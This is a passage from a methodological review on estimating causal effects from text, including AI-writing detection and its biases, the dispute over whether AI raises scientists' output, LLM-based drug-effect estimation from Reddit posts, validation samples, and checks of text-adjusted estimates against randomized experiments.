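Detectors can perform very poorly on text that a person wrote and an AI only polished. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) reports tests of four detectors on 100 human-written abstracts and 400 polished by AI. One detector flagged 18 of the human abstracts and 23 of the 100 that ChatGPT had polished. If half of all abstracts were polished this way, comparing flagged with unflagged ones would show only about 8% of the true effect. Another detector flagged just 2 human abstracts, but no more than 3 in any set of 100 polished ones.

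A measure of AI writing can also be above zero when no chatbot was available. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026) finds this for papers from before 2023 and attributes it to standardized writing and earlier language tools. Its analysis compares authors with themselves over time, which cancels out errors that stay constant for an author but would not remove errors that change, for instance if people started to imitate the style of chatbots.

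Detected use can be related to the outcome for several reasons. People who carefully edit AI-written text may remove its traces, so a detector would count some of the most careful users as non-users. Detected use can also vary with the writer's background. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) links detected AI writing to earlier experience with AI research, which could affect productivity by itself.

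If one flagged text is enough to label someone an AI user, people who write more are also more likely to be mislabeled. When a detector wrongly flags a share $p$ of human texts, the chance that it flags at least one of $n$ such texts is $1-(1-p)^n$. With a false-positive rate of 5%, someone who writes one paper without AI has a 5% chance of being labeled a user, while someone who writes 20 has a 64% chance. If the outcome is the number of papers, the label depends directly on the outcome.

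### Does AI make scientists publish more?

This problem is at the center of a dispute about the study by Kusumegi and colleagues, who analyzed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. They built a detector by comparing the words in abstracts from before 2023 with those in versions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. They dated each author's adoption of AI to the first month with a flagged abstract, then compared the author's output before and after with that of similar authors without flagged abstracts.

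Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI adoption was associated with 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. The increases were largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, reaching 89.3% on bioRxiv, which would fit with AI helping most with writing in a second language. They say their results do not establish causation, and they warn that productivity may itself influence when authors adopt AI.

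Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, show that this way of dating adoption produces an apparent increase even if AI has no effect. By definition, the month before the first flag contains no flagged paper, and months without flagged papers tend to be months with few papers. The months after adoption have no such restriction. For an author whose monthly output varies randomly around $\mu$ papers (a Poisson distribution), the average in the month before the first flag is

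$$\mu(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the chance that the detector flags any one paper. With one paper a month on average and random flags on 20% of papers, output seems to rise from 0.8 to 1, a gain of 25% that comes entirely from the dating rule.

Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 researchers whose output AI did not affect. When they tested the months after "adoption", they found a significant increase 99.8% of the time, compared with 4.9% when they assigned adoption dates at random. They then repeated the analysis on real arXiv data, using flags that contained no information about AI use.

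| What dates "adoption" | Average coefficient | Apparent increase in papers |
|---|---|---|
| AI detector | 0.36 | 43% |
| The words "data", "paper" or "find" | 0.37 | 45% |
| Random flags | 0.30 | 35% |
| AI detector, before ChatGPT existed | 0.11 | 12% |

An abstract containing the word "paper" thus predicted about the same increase as one the AI detector had flagged. Renault and colleagues conclude only that this design can't show an effect of AI on productivity, not that there is none.

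Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) reply in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They accept that the problem is real but argue that it explains only part of the increase. The size of the problem depends on how often a rule flags papers, and some of the critics' rules flagged more papers than the detector did. When papers were flagged at random as often as the detector flagged them, the detector's coefficient was still higher by 0.119, or by 0.183 with a stricter threshold. They also argue that random flags aren't a clean test, because if AI really makes some authors publish more, those authors will also collect more random flags.

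The reply's simplest alternative identifies adopters in one period and compares their output before and after it. Authors with flagged papers in 2023 posted 17.3% more papers in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, or 25.1% more with the stricter threshold. The same calculation on data from before ChatGPT showed a change of about zero. But this comparison has no control group, so anything else that raised output between 2022 and 2024 would count as an effect of AI. Another design, which includes future adopters in the control group, gave an increase of about 7%.

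The exchange leaves good evidence that authors with flagged papers increased their output. The estimated increase is now roughly 7% to 25%, depending on the method, down from the original overall estimates of 36.2% to 59.8%. Kusumegi and colleagues again make no causal claim. Someone may take up AI because they are starting a productive year and have more to write, and none of the new designs rules that out.

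A company could make the same mistake by assuming that each support agent started using AI on the date of the first transcript that a detector flags. Busy weeks have more transcripts, and therefore more first flags. Account records avoid this problem if they are accurate.

### Estimating drug effects from Reddit posts

Dhawan, Cotta and colleagues (2024), in *End-To-End Causal Effect Estimation from Unstructured Natural Language Data*, go further and have language models read the confounders, the treatment and the outcome from the same posts. They call their method NATURAL. One application compares two diabetes drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide, by the share of users who lost at least 5% of their weight. It has five steps:

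1. Collect posts and discard those that are clearly useless. The researchers started with 577,733 posts and comments from nine Reddit forums. Simple rules, such as requiring a drug's name and a word related to weight or blood sugar, left 50,654.
2. Have a language model keep only relevant posts that reveal both the drug and the weight loss, which left 4,619. Then remove any post whose author clearly wouldn't have qualified for the clinical trial that serves as the benchmark, which left 1,265.
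3. Have a model extract the confounders, including age, sex, starting weight and length of treatment. Where a post doesn't mention one, the model guesses.
4. Ask a model how likely each combination of drug and outcome is, given the post and the confounders.
5. Weight the answers by the propensity score, and give more weight to posts whose authors probably met the trial's entry criteria.

Leaving out the weights for the entry criteria, the estimate is

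$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{t,y} P(T=t, Y=y \mid W_i, X_i)\left[\frac{t\,y}{\hat e(X_i)} - \frac{(1-t)\,y}{1-\hat e(X_i)}\right]$$

where $W_i$ is the post and $X_i$ the extracted confounders. The propensity score $\hat e(x)$ is the average probability of tirzepatide among posts with confounders $x$. Suppose a post leaves some doubt, and the model gives an 80% probability that its author took tirzepatide and lost enough weight, and a 4% probability that the author took semaglutide and did. With a propensity score of 0.5, the post contributes 0.80/0.5 − 0.04/0.5 = 1.52 to the average. Using probabilities lets an ambiguous post count partly toward each possibility.

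Like any adjustment method, this one requires overlap and no unmeasured confounding. It also makes a much stronger assumption, that the model's probabilities equal the true ones for people who write such posts. This is easy to satisfy if people state every variable plainly in their posts. If the posts were blank, the model would have to encode the results of the treatment already. Real posts fall in between, and Dhawan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is nearly impossible to test formally.

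They tested NATURAL on six datasets. For two of them, they took randomized marketing experiments, added confounding by dropping some cases, and had a language model write a social media post for each remaining person. For the other four, they used real Reddit posts and compared the estimates with clinical trial results. All figures are in percentage points, and each drug comparison is the second drug's result minus the first's.

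| Dataset | Outcome | Experiment | NATURAL | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillstrom (generated posts) | Marketing response | 6.1 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Retail Hero (generated posts) | Marketing response | 3.3 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Semaglutide, tirzepatide | Lost at least 5% of weight | 10.1 | 9.1 | −33.6 |
| Semaglutide, liraglutide | Lost at least 10% of weight | −14.7 | −12.5 | −83.6 |
| Erenumab, topiramate | Stopped because of side effects | 28.3 | 25.6 | 29.1 |
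| OnabotulinumtoxinA, topiramate | Stopped because of side effects | 41.0 | 42.5 | 21.6 |

The version of NATURAL in the table came within 3 points of the experiment every time. That is impressive for the larger effects, but on Retail Hero an estimate of 0.4 would also have been within 3 points. The semaglutide–tirzepatide result is weaker evidence because the researchers knew the trial's result when they chose the filters, prompts and categories. They then kept those choices fixed for the other three drug comparisons. The erenumab comparison shows little about the adjustment, since the uncorrected estimate was already closer to the trial. Other versions of the method missed by more, in one case by 7.6 points.

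Estimates can also depend heavily on who writes posts. When Dhawan and colleagues made the chance of posting depend on people's characteristics, the Hillstrom estimate fell to −3.5, so a helpful campaign appeared harmful. For the drug comparisons, they picked pairs of similar treatments, hoping that users of each would be about equally likely to post. An analyst using public posts to compare working with an AI tool and working without AI couldn't easily assume this.

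### Could the model have known the trial results?

The four clinical trials appeared between 2019 and 2022, before the release of the two models that supplied the estimates, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. The models' training data may therefore have included the trial results. Suppose the outcome is unclear in 40% of posts, and the model fills it in based on the trial results in its training data. If the posts alone would show no difference and the trial found a 10-point difference, the estimate would be about 4 points, all of it from the trial.

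The filters limit this problem because they keep only posts that reveal a drug and an outcome. But the model also guesses missing confounders and assigns the final probabilities, and memory could influence both. Estimates were more accurate with larger models, and with a model's guesses instead of random ones. These improvements could come from better reading or better recall.

Language models can recall texts of this kind. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of descriptions of US congressional bills and asked it to finish them. Its answers were far closer to the real descriptions than two random descriptions are to each other, and some matched word for word. Telling the model to ignore information from after a certain date made no measurable difference.

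Ludwig and colleagues therefore require *no training leakage* when a researcher tests how well a model predicts, meaning that the model's training data must not overlap with the test data in a way that makes the model look better than it is. One safe design tests a model with fixed, published weights on documents that appeared after its release. For NATURAL, that would mean using trials whose results came out after the models' training ended. Replacing the drugs' names with invented ones would be an easier check. Dhawan and colleagues report neither check, and nobody appears to have independently replicated their results as of early December 2026. They recommend using the method to decide which trials to run, and confirming its estimates by experiment before making important decisions.

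### Checking a random sample by hand

For labels that go into an estimate, Ludwig and colleagues also require a *validation sample*: a random subset of texts that people label by a procedure the researcher would trust for all of them. This sample reveals the model's average error in each group, which the analyst can subtract:

$$\hat\tau = \big(\bar{\hat Y}_1 - \bar{\hat Y}_0\big) - \big(\bar\Delta_1 - \bar\Delta_0\big)$$

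The first bracket is the model's estimate of the difference between the groups, and $\bar\Delta_1$ and $\bar\Delta_0$ are the model's average errors on the checked tickets with and without AI. In the example with the fluent AI, suppose people check 200 random tickets from each group and find average errors of +8.5 points with AI and −0.5 points without it. The corrected estimate is then 9 − 9 = 0.

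The interval also has to allow for the small size of the checked sample. Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, give the variance. Each group of $h$ texts, $\ell$ of them checked, contributes

$$\frac{1}{\ell}\left[\frac{\ell}{h}\,\text{Var}(Y) + \left(1-\frac{\ell}{h}\right)\text{Var}(\hat Y - Y)\right]$$

The table applies this to the example, where the true effect is zero.

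| Labels used | Average estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The model's, for all 2,000 tickets | 9 points | ± 3.8 points |
| People's, for 400 tickets | 0 points | ± 9.0 points |
| Both, with the correction | 0 points | ± 7.0 points |

The model's labels alone give the narrowest interval, but it is centered on the wrong value. Combining them with the human labels is as precise as having people check about 660 tickets instead of 400, and the gain would be larger with a more accurate model. If the variance of the model's errors exceeded that of the true outcome, the combined estimate would be less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

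An ordinary log also needs adjustment for confounders, which can be combined with the correction for labeling errors. Suppose people check a random 20% of tickets. The analyst keeps the model's label for each unchecked ticket and subtracts five times the model's error from the label of each checked one, because each checked ticket represents five. A ticket that the model wrongly counted as resolved gets 1 − 5 × 1 = −4. These corrected values are right on average and can replace the outcome in the doubly robust score. Checking labels does not correct for confounders that the text misses.

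Ludwig and colleagues tested the correction on 10,000 congressional bills that trained people had already sorted by topic. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, had a language model label the topics, and used the human labels for 250 of them. For the typical combination of question and prompt, 95% intervals from uncorrected labels contained the right answer 78% of the time with GPT-5-nano and 92% with GPT-4o. For the worst 5% of combinations, those rates were at most 39% and 64%. After correction, the typical rate was about 93% for every model they tried. Results were similar with 125 human labels.

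A validation sample also makes it harder to get a desired result by trying different models and prompts. In another test, Ludwig and colleagues used five models and nine prompts to label financial headlines as good or bad news, and the sign of the estimated relation to stock returns depended on which model and prompt they used. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), some choice of model and prompt could give a wrong conclusion for 56.7% to 96.3% of the many hypotheses studied, depending on which models and prompts were allowed. With the correction, every choice estimates the same quantity, though some give wider intervals.

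The human labels have to be better than the model's. Someone reading a transcript may also be misled by fluent prose, so for a support desk it may be better to call the customers in the sample and ask whether the problem was solved. People can't reliably tell from a text whether its writer used AI, so account records or questions to the writers would be better than labels from reading. If nobody can say what a correct label would be, as with a vague idea like the "quality" of a conversation, a validation sample can't show whether the model's labels are right.

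### When both columns contain errors

Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Estimation of Causal Effects Under Two-Phase Sampling*, deal with errors in the treatment and the outcome together. They work with medical records, where staff can check a small share of cases against the full charts. Adapted to a support desk, the basic procedure is:

1. In the checked tickets, learn to predict true AI use and the true outcome from everything recorded for all tickets, including the unreliable labels.
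2. Apply these predictions to the whole log.
3. Among tickets with the same confounders, divide the expected number that were both AI-assisted and resolved by the expected number that were AI-assisted. Do the same for tickets without AI.
4. Average the difference between the two rates over all tickets.

As in double machine learning, a further term corrects for errors in the prediction models.

The checked tickets don't have to be a simple random sample. If AI use is rare, people can check a larger share of the tickets that a detector flags, and the analyst gives each of those less weight. But the choice of tickets must depend only on information recorded for every ticket, and every kind of ticket needs some chance of being checked. If agents could choose which of their own tickets to submit, they might leave out their failures, and the correction would be wrong.

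### Outcomes that nobody thought to measure

Sometimes an analyst doesn't know in advance what the AI might have changed. A language model can read texts from both groups and suggest differences, such as more sympathy in replies written with AI. If the model considers 200 possible differences and none is real, about 10 will still look significant at the usual 5% level. Testing a suggested difference on the same texts it came from would therefore be misleading.

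Carlson's study of emails corrected for the number of features it tested. Modarressi and colleagues instead split the texts at random into two halves. A language model is given the first half with its group labels and proposes a few themes, with a scale for each. The researcher may then drop or rewrite themes. Next, people who don't know which group each text belongs to score the second half, and the analyst compares the scores between groups. The usual confidence intervals are valid because the second half played no part in choosing the themes.

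People still need to check the language model's scores for the second half, even though those texts are new. If the theme is sympathy and the model counts every routine apology as sympathy, the analyst may find a real difference in apologies and report it as a difference in sympathy. The correction with a validation sample works here too, so people need to score only some of the texts.

Modarressi and colleagues tried this on 200 abstracts of econometrics papers, which one of the researchers had sorted into two groups by whether they matched that researcher's interests. They first checked whether the groups differed. Given half of the abstracts, a model predicted the groups of the rest with 86% accuracy, compared with 71% for always predicting the larger group. When they shuffled the group labels 10,000 times, the model's accuracy was never as high. A few themes, such as a focus on causal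 inference, captured nearly all of the difference that the model could detect.

Interests are not a treatment, so this example shows only that the method can describe a difference between two sets of texts. In an ordinary log, the analyst would also have to adjust the scores for confounders, as with any other outcome. Someone also has to judge the themes, because one such as "mentions the assistant" may separate the two groups perfectly but show only who had the AI.

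## How well do text-adjusted estimates reproduce the results of randomized experiments?

An estimate may be wrong even if the analyst cuts the text at the right moment, has people check the labels and chooses both nuisance models carefully. The best way to find out is to try the same method where a randomized experiment has already measured the effect. Researchers have done this for decades with other kinds of data, but rarely with text.

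### Why good predictions are not enough

Developers usually test a machine learning model by hiding some of the answers from it. This works for a model that predicts which tickets agents will resolve, because the log records what happened to each ticket. But no log records the AI's effect on a ticket, so an analyst can't test an estimate of that effect the same way.

Testing the nuisance models' predictions doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier example, where messages reveal a ticket's difficulty only 80% of the time, a model could predict exactly how often agents resolve tickets that look easy or hard, with and without AI. Adjusting with that model would still give an estimated effect of −10.5 points, when the true effect is +5. The log shows how tickets turned out when agents chose to use the AI on them, but not how those same tickets would have turned out without it, and the effect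 depends on both.

Very accurate predictions from a propensity model can be a bad sign, because they may mean that treated and untreated cases don't overlap.

### Three kinds of test

*RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation* (Keith, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways to test a causal estimation method against a known answer. The main ones differ in how much of the data is real and how much the tester specifies.

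| Test | What is real | What the tester decides | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-synthetic | Usually the texts | Who gets the treatment and how outcomes arise | Whether a method works under invented rules |
| Thinned experiment | The texts, the outcomes and the effect | Which cases to discard, and so what the confounding is | Whether a method removes a chosen confounder from real data |
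| Experiment paired with a non-randomized group | Everything, including the reasons for treatment | Mainly which group to compare | How much real confounding a method leaves in one setting |

Semi-synthetic tests are the easiest to run, and they can expose a method that fails even when the text contains the confounder. But real outcomes may depend on a text in ways that no simulation includes. In the sparse-autoencoder simulations, for example, the treatment added exactly 2 to every outcome. In some tests the text is synthetic too, as in *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding*, where a language model wrote the patients' descriptions. Keith and colleagues also warn that simulations involve so many choices that testers may unintentionally favor their own method.

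Paired tests avoid these problems, but they need a non-randomized group that resembles the people in the experiment, and such groups are rare. Thinning needs only the experiment's data. The tester discards some cases in a way that creates confounding, then checks whether a method can recover the experiment's original result.

### How to thin an experiment

Keith and colleagues' procedure, *rejection sampling*, has five steps:

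1. Choose a characteristic $C$ that the experiment recorded before treatment and that is related to the outcome.
2. Choose a new propensity score $P^*(T=1 \mid C)$ that depends on $C$ and is always above 0 and below 1.
3. For each case, divide the new probability of the treatment it received by that treatment's probability in the experiment.
4. Divide this ratio by the largest ratio for any case, $M$, and keep the case with the resulting probability.
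5. Give the remaining cases to the method without revealing $C$, and compare its estimate with the result of the full experiment.

The probability of keeping a case with treatment $t$ and characteristic $c$ is therefore

$$\frac{1}{M} \times \frac{P^*(T=t \mid C=c)}{P(T=t)}$$

In one of Keith and colleagues' simulations, for example, half the cases have $C=0$ and half have $C=1$, and the experiment treats 30% of each group. The treatment raises the outcome by 1.5 when $C=0$ and by 3.5 when $C=1$, so the average effect is 2.5. The tester wants a log in which 26.9% of cases with $C=0$ and 81.8% of cases with $C=1$ get the treatment.

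The largest ratio is 0.818/0.3 = 2.73, for treated cases with $C=1$, so the tester keeps all of them. For untreated cases with $C=1$, the ratio is 0.182/0.7 = 0.26, so the tester keeps 0.26/2.73 = 9.6% of them. The table shows what happens on average to 1,000 cases. Its last column is for an earlier method that Gentzel and colleagues proposed in 2021.

| Cases | In the experiment | Chance of staying | Remaining | Remaining with the earlier method |
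|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C=0$, treated | 150 | 32.9% | 49 | 40 |
| $C=0$, untreated | 350 | 38.3% | 134 | 256 |
| $C=1$, treated | 150 | 100% | 150 | 123 |
| $C=1$, untreated | 350 | 9.6% | 33 | 64 |

The remaining cases now resemble an ordinary log with confounding. The raw comparison gives an effect of about 3.3 because most treated cases have $C=1$ and most untreated cases have $C=0$. Adjusting for $C$ gives the correct 2.5, because half the cases still have $C=1$ and half have $C=0$.

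The earlier method changes these proportions. It draws a treatment for each case using the new probabilities and keeps the case only if the draw matches the treatment it received. Since 70% of the cases in this experiment are untreated, matches are more common where the new probabilities also favor no treatment. The method therefore keeps 59% of cases with $C=0$ but 37% of those with $C=1$. Adjusting for $C$ still gives the right effects of 1.5 and 3.5, but it averages them over a population in which 39% of cases have $C=1$, so the estimated average effect is 2.27 instead of 2.5.

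A method cannot recover the original proportions from the remaining cases, so even a perfect method with unlimited data would seem to fail. A tester might then reject it for an error that the test caused. This would not happen if the effect were the same for every case, because the proportions would not matter.

Keith and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the analyst knew $C$ and adjusted for it correctly. The average error was 0.222 with the earlier method and 0.009 with rejection sampling. The 95% intervals contained the experiment's result in none of the simulations with the earlier method and 97% with rejection sampling. When the simulated experiment treated half the cases, the earlier method's average error was also 0.009, because it then keeps half of the cases at each value of $C$ and so leaves their proportions unchanged.

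### Two buttons on a search site

Keith and colleagues then took a subsample of the data from a real experiment. In June 2022, Semantic Scholar, a search site for academic papers, randomly varied the order of two buttons on each paper's page, one that opened a PDF and one that opened a new "enhanced reader". The experiment's data cover 69,675 visits. Putting the enhanced reader button first raised the share of visits in which the user clicked on it by 11.3 percentage points.

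The researchers tested methods on a subgroup of 4,379 visits to papers in physics or medicine, in which the effect was 9.6 points. Users' odds of clicking on the enhanced reader were 1.8 times as high in one field as in the other, so field could serve as the confounder. The researchers removed visits so that the enhanced reader came first in about 85% of the remaining visits for one field and 15% for the other. They gave the methods only the text of each paper's title and abstract, as yes/no columns recording whether each of 2,000 words appeared.

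These words were an almost perfect substitute for the field, since a simple classifier could predict the field from them with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1.

The researchers repeated the thinning 100 times. Without adjustment, the estimates were off by an average of 21% of the true effect, or about 2 points. Adjusting for the field itself reduced the average error to 12%. The table shows the errors when the methods could use only the words.

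| Method | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | 1.46 | 0.24 |
| Propensity weights alone | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Double machine learning | 1.91 | 0.13 |

The last row uses the simpler version of double machine learning described earlier. This method was nearly as accurate as adjusting for the field itself when it used boosted trees, but with logistic regression it was off by about 18 points on average, nine times the error from ignoring the text. The words identified the field almost perfectly, so the large error came from the estimation rather than from missing information.

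The usual measure of predictive accuracy did not reveal the problem. On visits not used in training, the two kinds of model had almost the same average precision, which measures how well a model ranks cases. For predicting which button came first, it was 0.59 for logistic regression and 0.60 for boosted trees. For predicting clicks, both scored 0.03 when the PDF button came first and 0.13 when the enhanced reader button came first.

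Much of the difference may arise because the researchers trained the logistic regressions to give clicks and non-clicks equal total weight, a common practice when one outcome is rare. Only about 7% of visits led to a click, but a model trained this way tends to predict probabilities as if about half did. It can still rank the visits well and so have high average precision, which depends only on the ranking. An analyst could catch this error by comparing the average predicted probability with the actual share of clicks.

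Boosted trees may not do as well with embeddings. Here each column represented one word, so a single split on a word such as "patients" could do much to separate the two fields. An embedding might spread the same information over hundreds of columns.

The test was also too small to rank the better methods. The subgroup had only 34 clicks for the rarer field, and even adjusting for the field itself improved on no adjustment by less than 1 point. In a second subgroup, 2,238 visits to engineering and business papers, the average error was 0.14 times the effect both without adjustment and with adjustment for the field. Confounding there was so weak compared with the noise that the results provide little evidence about whether adjusting for the text removed it.

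### Confounding that the tester chose

A method that passes a test like this can remove one kind of confounding, which the tester chose and could measure. Treatment was otherwise random, so the test contained no other confounding.

People's reasons for using AI may differ from the rule a tester uses to create confounding in experimental data. Suppose a company randomly assigns an AI assistant to tickets, then drops some of them so that the remaining tickets with AI differ in difficulty from those without it. Even if the company's method recovers the right effect from the customers' messages, it could fail on ordinary logs if agents there use the AI when they are tired, or after learning something from a customer by phone. Failing the test would be more informative than passing it, because a method that can't remove known, simple confounding probably can't be trusted with unknown kinds.

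A paper's field is obvious from its abstract, but an engineer's rating of a ticket's difficulty may be only partly evident from the message. Thinning by that rating would make the test more demanding, because it would check both the estimation and whether the text contains enough information about difficulty. If adjusting for the rating itself gave the right effect and adjusting for the text did not, the text or its representation lacked information about difficulty, or the nuisance models failed to use it.

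### From job training to Facebook

Of the three kinds of test, only paired tests include people's real reasons for getting a treatment. The best-known example is Robert LaLonde's 1986 study of a job training program, which *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2025) revisits with modern methods. The program served people with very poor job prospects, such as former prisoners and high school dropouts, and randomly chose which applicants to admit. According to the experiment, it raised annual earnings by about $851 for women and $886 for men.

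LaLonde then replaced the randomized control group with people from two national surveys and adjusted for characteristics such as age, education, race and earlier earnings. The estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative. Checking how well each model fitted the data gave little guidance about which estimate to believe.

Poor overlap was one reason for the failure. Men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 and $19,000 for men in the two surveys. In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba took a subset of the men in the experiment for whom an extra year of earnings was available, and compared participants only with similar survey members. Their estimates came close to the experimental result for that subset, $1,794.

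Imbens and Xu find that once treated and untreated cases overlap, a range of modern methods give similar estimates. But when they applied such methods to earnings from before the program, which the program could not have changed, the results generally suggested that confounding remained. The data had only about ten variables for each person, so many possible confounders were not recorded. Different methods can therefore give similar estimates because they all fail to adjust for the same confounder.

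LaLonde's design also makes the source of an error hard to identify, because the survey members differed from the participants in many ways besides how they came to be untreated. A cleaner design first randomly decides who will have their treatment assigned by chance and who will choose it themselves. *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) discusses two studies of this kind, with 445 and 202 participants. Both were too small to show that letting people choose had caused any bias, so they couldn't show that adjustment had removed it.

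### When one column beats thousands

Eckles and Bakshy's own study was far larger and measured how much more likely Facebook users are to share a link after seeing that a friend has shared it. An observational comparison is heavily confounded, because friends have similar interests and might have shared the same link anyway. In the experiment, Facebook hid friends' posts of particular links from randomly chosen users. Those who saw such a post were 6.8 times as likely to share the link as those from whom it was hidden.

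Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the hidden-post group with 677 million cases in which users happened not to see a friend's post. The table shows how the estimate changed as they adjusted for more information.

| Information used for adjustment | Times as likely to share | Too high by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 320% |
| Age and gender | 22.4 | 231% |
| Age, gender and general Facebook activity | 20.0 | 195% |
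| The same, plus past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 11.6 | 71% |
| Age, gender and past sharing from the same website | 8.9 | 31% |
| All of the above | 7.4 | 10% |

The last estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the experimental result. Most of the improvement came from adjusting for one variable, how often the user had shared links from the same website in the previous six months. Adjusting for only that variable, age and gender came closer to the experimental result than adjusting for thousands of variables that did not include it.

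That column was useful only if people had a history of sharing from the website. For the 20% of websites that were least popular before the study, adjusting for any of the sets of columns left about the same large bias. An analyst studying a newly released AI tool may have the same difficulty, because nobody has a history of using it. Adjusting for closely related behavior, such as how often a support agent used to ask colleagues for help with similar tickets, might partly make up for the missing history.

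### When thousands of columns are not enough

Results from advertising are less encouraging. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook in 2019 and 2020. Facebook randomly excluded some users from each campaign, which made it possible to measure the true effect. The researchers then ignored the excluded users and compared people who had seen an ad with people who had been eligible to see it but hadn't.

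They used double machine learning with neural networks to adjust for more than 5,000 features, including users' interests, their earlier purchases and other relevant actions, and Facebook's own predictions of how likely each user was to respond. The table shows the median *lift*, the percentage by which the ads increased an action among people who saw them.

| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
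|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning came closer to the experimental results than the raw comparison did about four fifths of the time, but its estimates still differed significantly from those results in about three quarters of cases. An advertiser who relied on the median figures would have thought ads were nearly five times as effective at producing purchases as they were. The accuracy of the outcome model's predictions was not consistently related to the accuracy of the estimated effect.

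Gordon and colleagues see this as more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Facebook chooses each ad through an auction that uses constantly changing information about the user and the competing ads, and it doesn't normally keep all of that information. Even 5,000 features therefore left out part of why one user saw an ad and another didn't.

Both Facebook studies had thousands of columns, so the number of columns can't explain why one study's estimate came so much closer to its experimental result. A more likely explanation is that past sharing captured most of why people saw their friends' links, while the advertising features didn't capture enough of what happened in the auctions. Those features did include earlier purchases, so adjusting for even closely related past behavior doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate.

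Even an embedding with thousands of columns can't capture reasons for using the AI that the text doesn't contain.

### Has anyone tested modern embeddings this way?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison between estimates adjusted with a modern language model's embeddings and the results of an experiment on the same people. Researchers still test new methods mostly by simulation, as in the sparse-autoencoder study from September 2026. Dawoud and El-Shamy list a comparison with a randomized trial as future work.

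In the closest test, Wyss, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared drugs among patients aged 65 or older, using insurance claims and clinical notes from the year before each patient started a drug (*Natural language processing for scalable feature engineering and ultra-high-dimensional confounding adjustment*). They turned the notes into variables in five ways, including counts of words and word pairs, a list of medical terms, and embeddings from BERT and a biomedical version of it. They then used the lasso to estimate propensity scores.

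The table shows *hazard ratios*, which compare how quickly a complication occurs in two groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The adjusted figures shown are those that differ most from the unadjusted estimate.

| Comparison | Unadjusted | Adjusted | Expected from earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or low dose of an acid-reducing drug | 2.77 | 1.38 | About 1 |
| Two kinds of blood-pressure drug | 0.59 | 1.01 | About 1 |
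| Anti-inflammatory painkillers or opioids | 0.41 | 0.81 | Above 1 |

Much of this improvement came from the insurance claims. The notes moved the estimates further in the expected direction for the acid-reducing drugs and the painkillers, but made no real difference for the blood-pressure drugs. The painkiller estimate still suggested that anti-inflammatory drugs protect the kidneys, which they are known to harm. Wyss and colleagues conclude that the notes may provide a modest benefit.

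Word counts moved the estimates further than embeddings did in the two comparisons where the notes helped. This is weak evidence against embeddings, because the researchers grouped the BERT embeddings into clusters and recorded only which clusters appeared in a patient's notes, which discards much of the information in an embedding. BERT is also far less capable than current language models. The benchmark came from trials and clinical knowledge about other patients, so it could show whether an estimate had moved in a plausible direction but not exactly how much error remained.

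*Uncovering interpretable potential confounders in electronic medical records* (Zeng, Gensheimer and colleagues, 2022) compared treatments for prostate and lung cancer, adjusting for words in clinical notes that predicted both treatment and survival. Adding these words to the usual columns, such as age and cancer stage, moved the estimates toward the results of randomized trials. But the trials again involved other patients, and the benchmark for lung cancer had only 58. The same objection applies to NATURAL, whose estimates from Reddit posts came close to trial results.

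Researchers have suitable data for a better test. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) uses a language model to process the abstracts of scientific papers from an experiment on whether free access increases citations. The aim is to make the experiment's result more precise, so there is no confounding to remove. But someone could create confounding by thinning the experiment by, say, the papers' subject, and then check whether embeddings of the abstracts recover the original effect. An experiment on an AI assistant would allow the same test if it randomized individual tickets, recorded the text from before the AI got involved, and had enough tickets for a precise estimate after thinning.

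## What do experiments on AI assistance show about estimates from usage data?

Several companies have tested AI assistants in randomized experiments, but as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have used such an experiment to check an estimate adjusted for text. We therefore don't know how much of the confounding in AI usage data we can remove by adjusting for text. We can compare some of the experiments' results with simpler non-randomized estimates, such as the change in the same people's performance after they got an AI assistant. The differences show how large an error text adjustment might have to correct, and their likely causes suggest whether it could do so.

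### Before and after at Alibaba

In Alibaba's experiment, the agents who got the AI assistant worked for four weeks without it and then four weeks with it. Ni and colleagues report how these agents' averages changed. They also used the control group to estimate the effect of access, shown in the last column of the table.

| | Before | With access | Change | Effect in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
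| Time to identify the problem | 41.2 seconds | 38.6 seconds | −6.2% | −7.9% |
| Length of the chat | 534 seconds | 508 seconds | −5.0% | −1.1% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.27 | +0.11 | +0.042 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | 43% | 40% | −3 points | −1.2 points |

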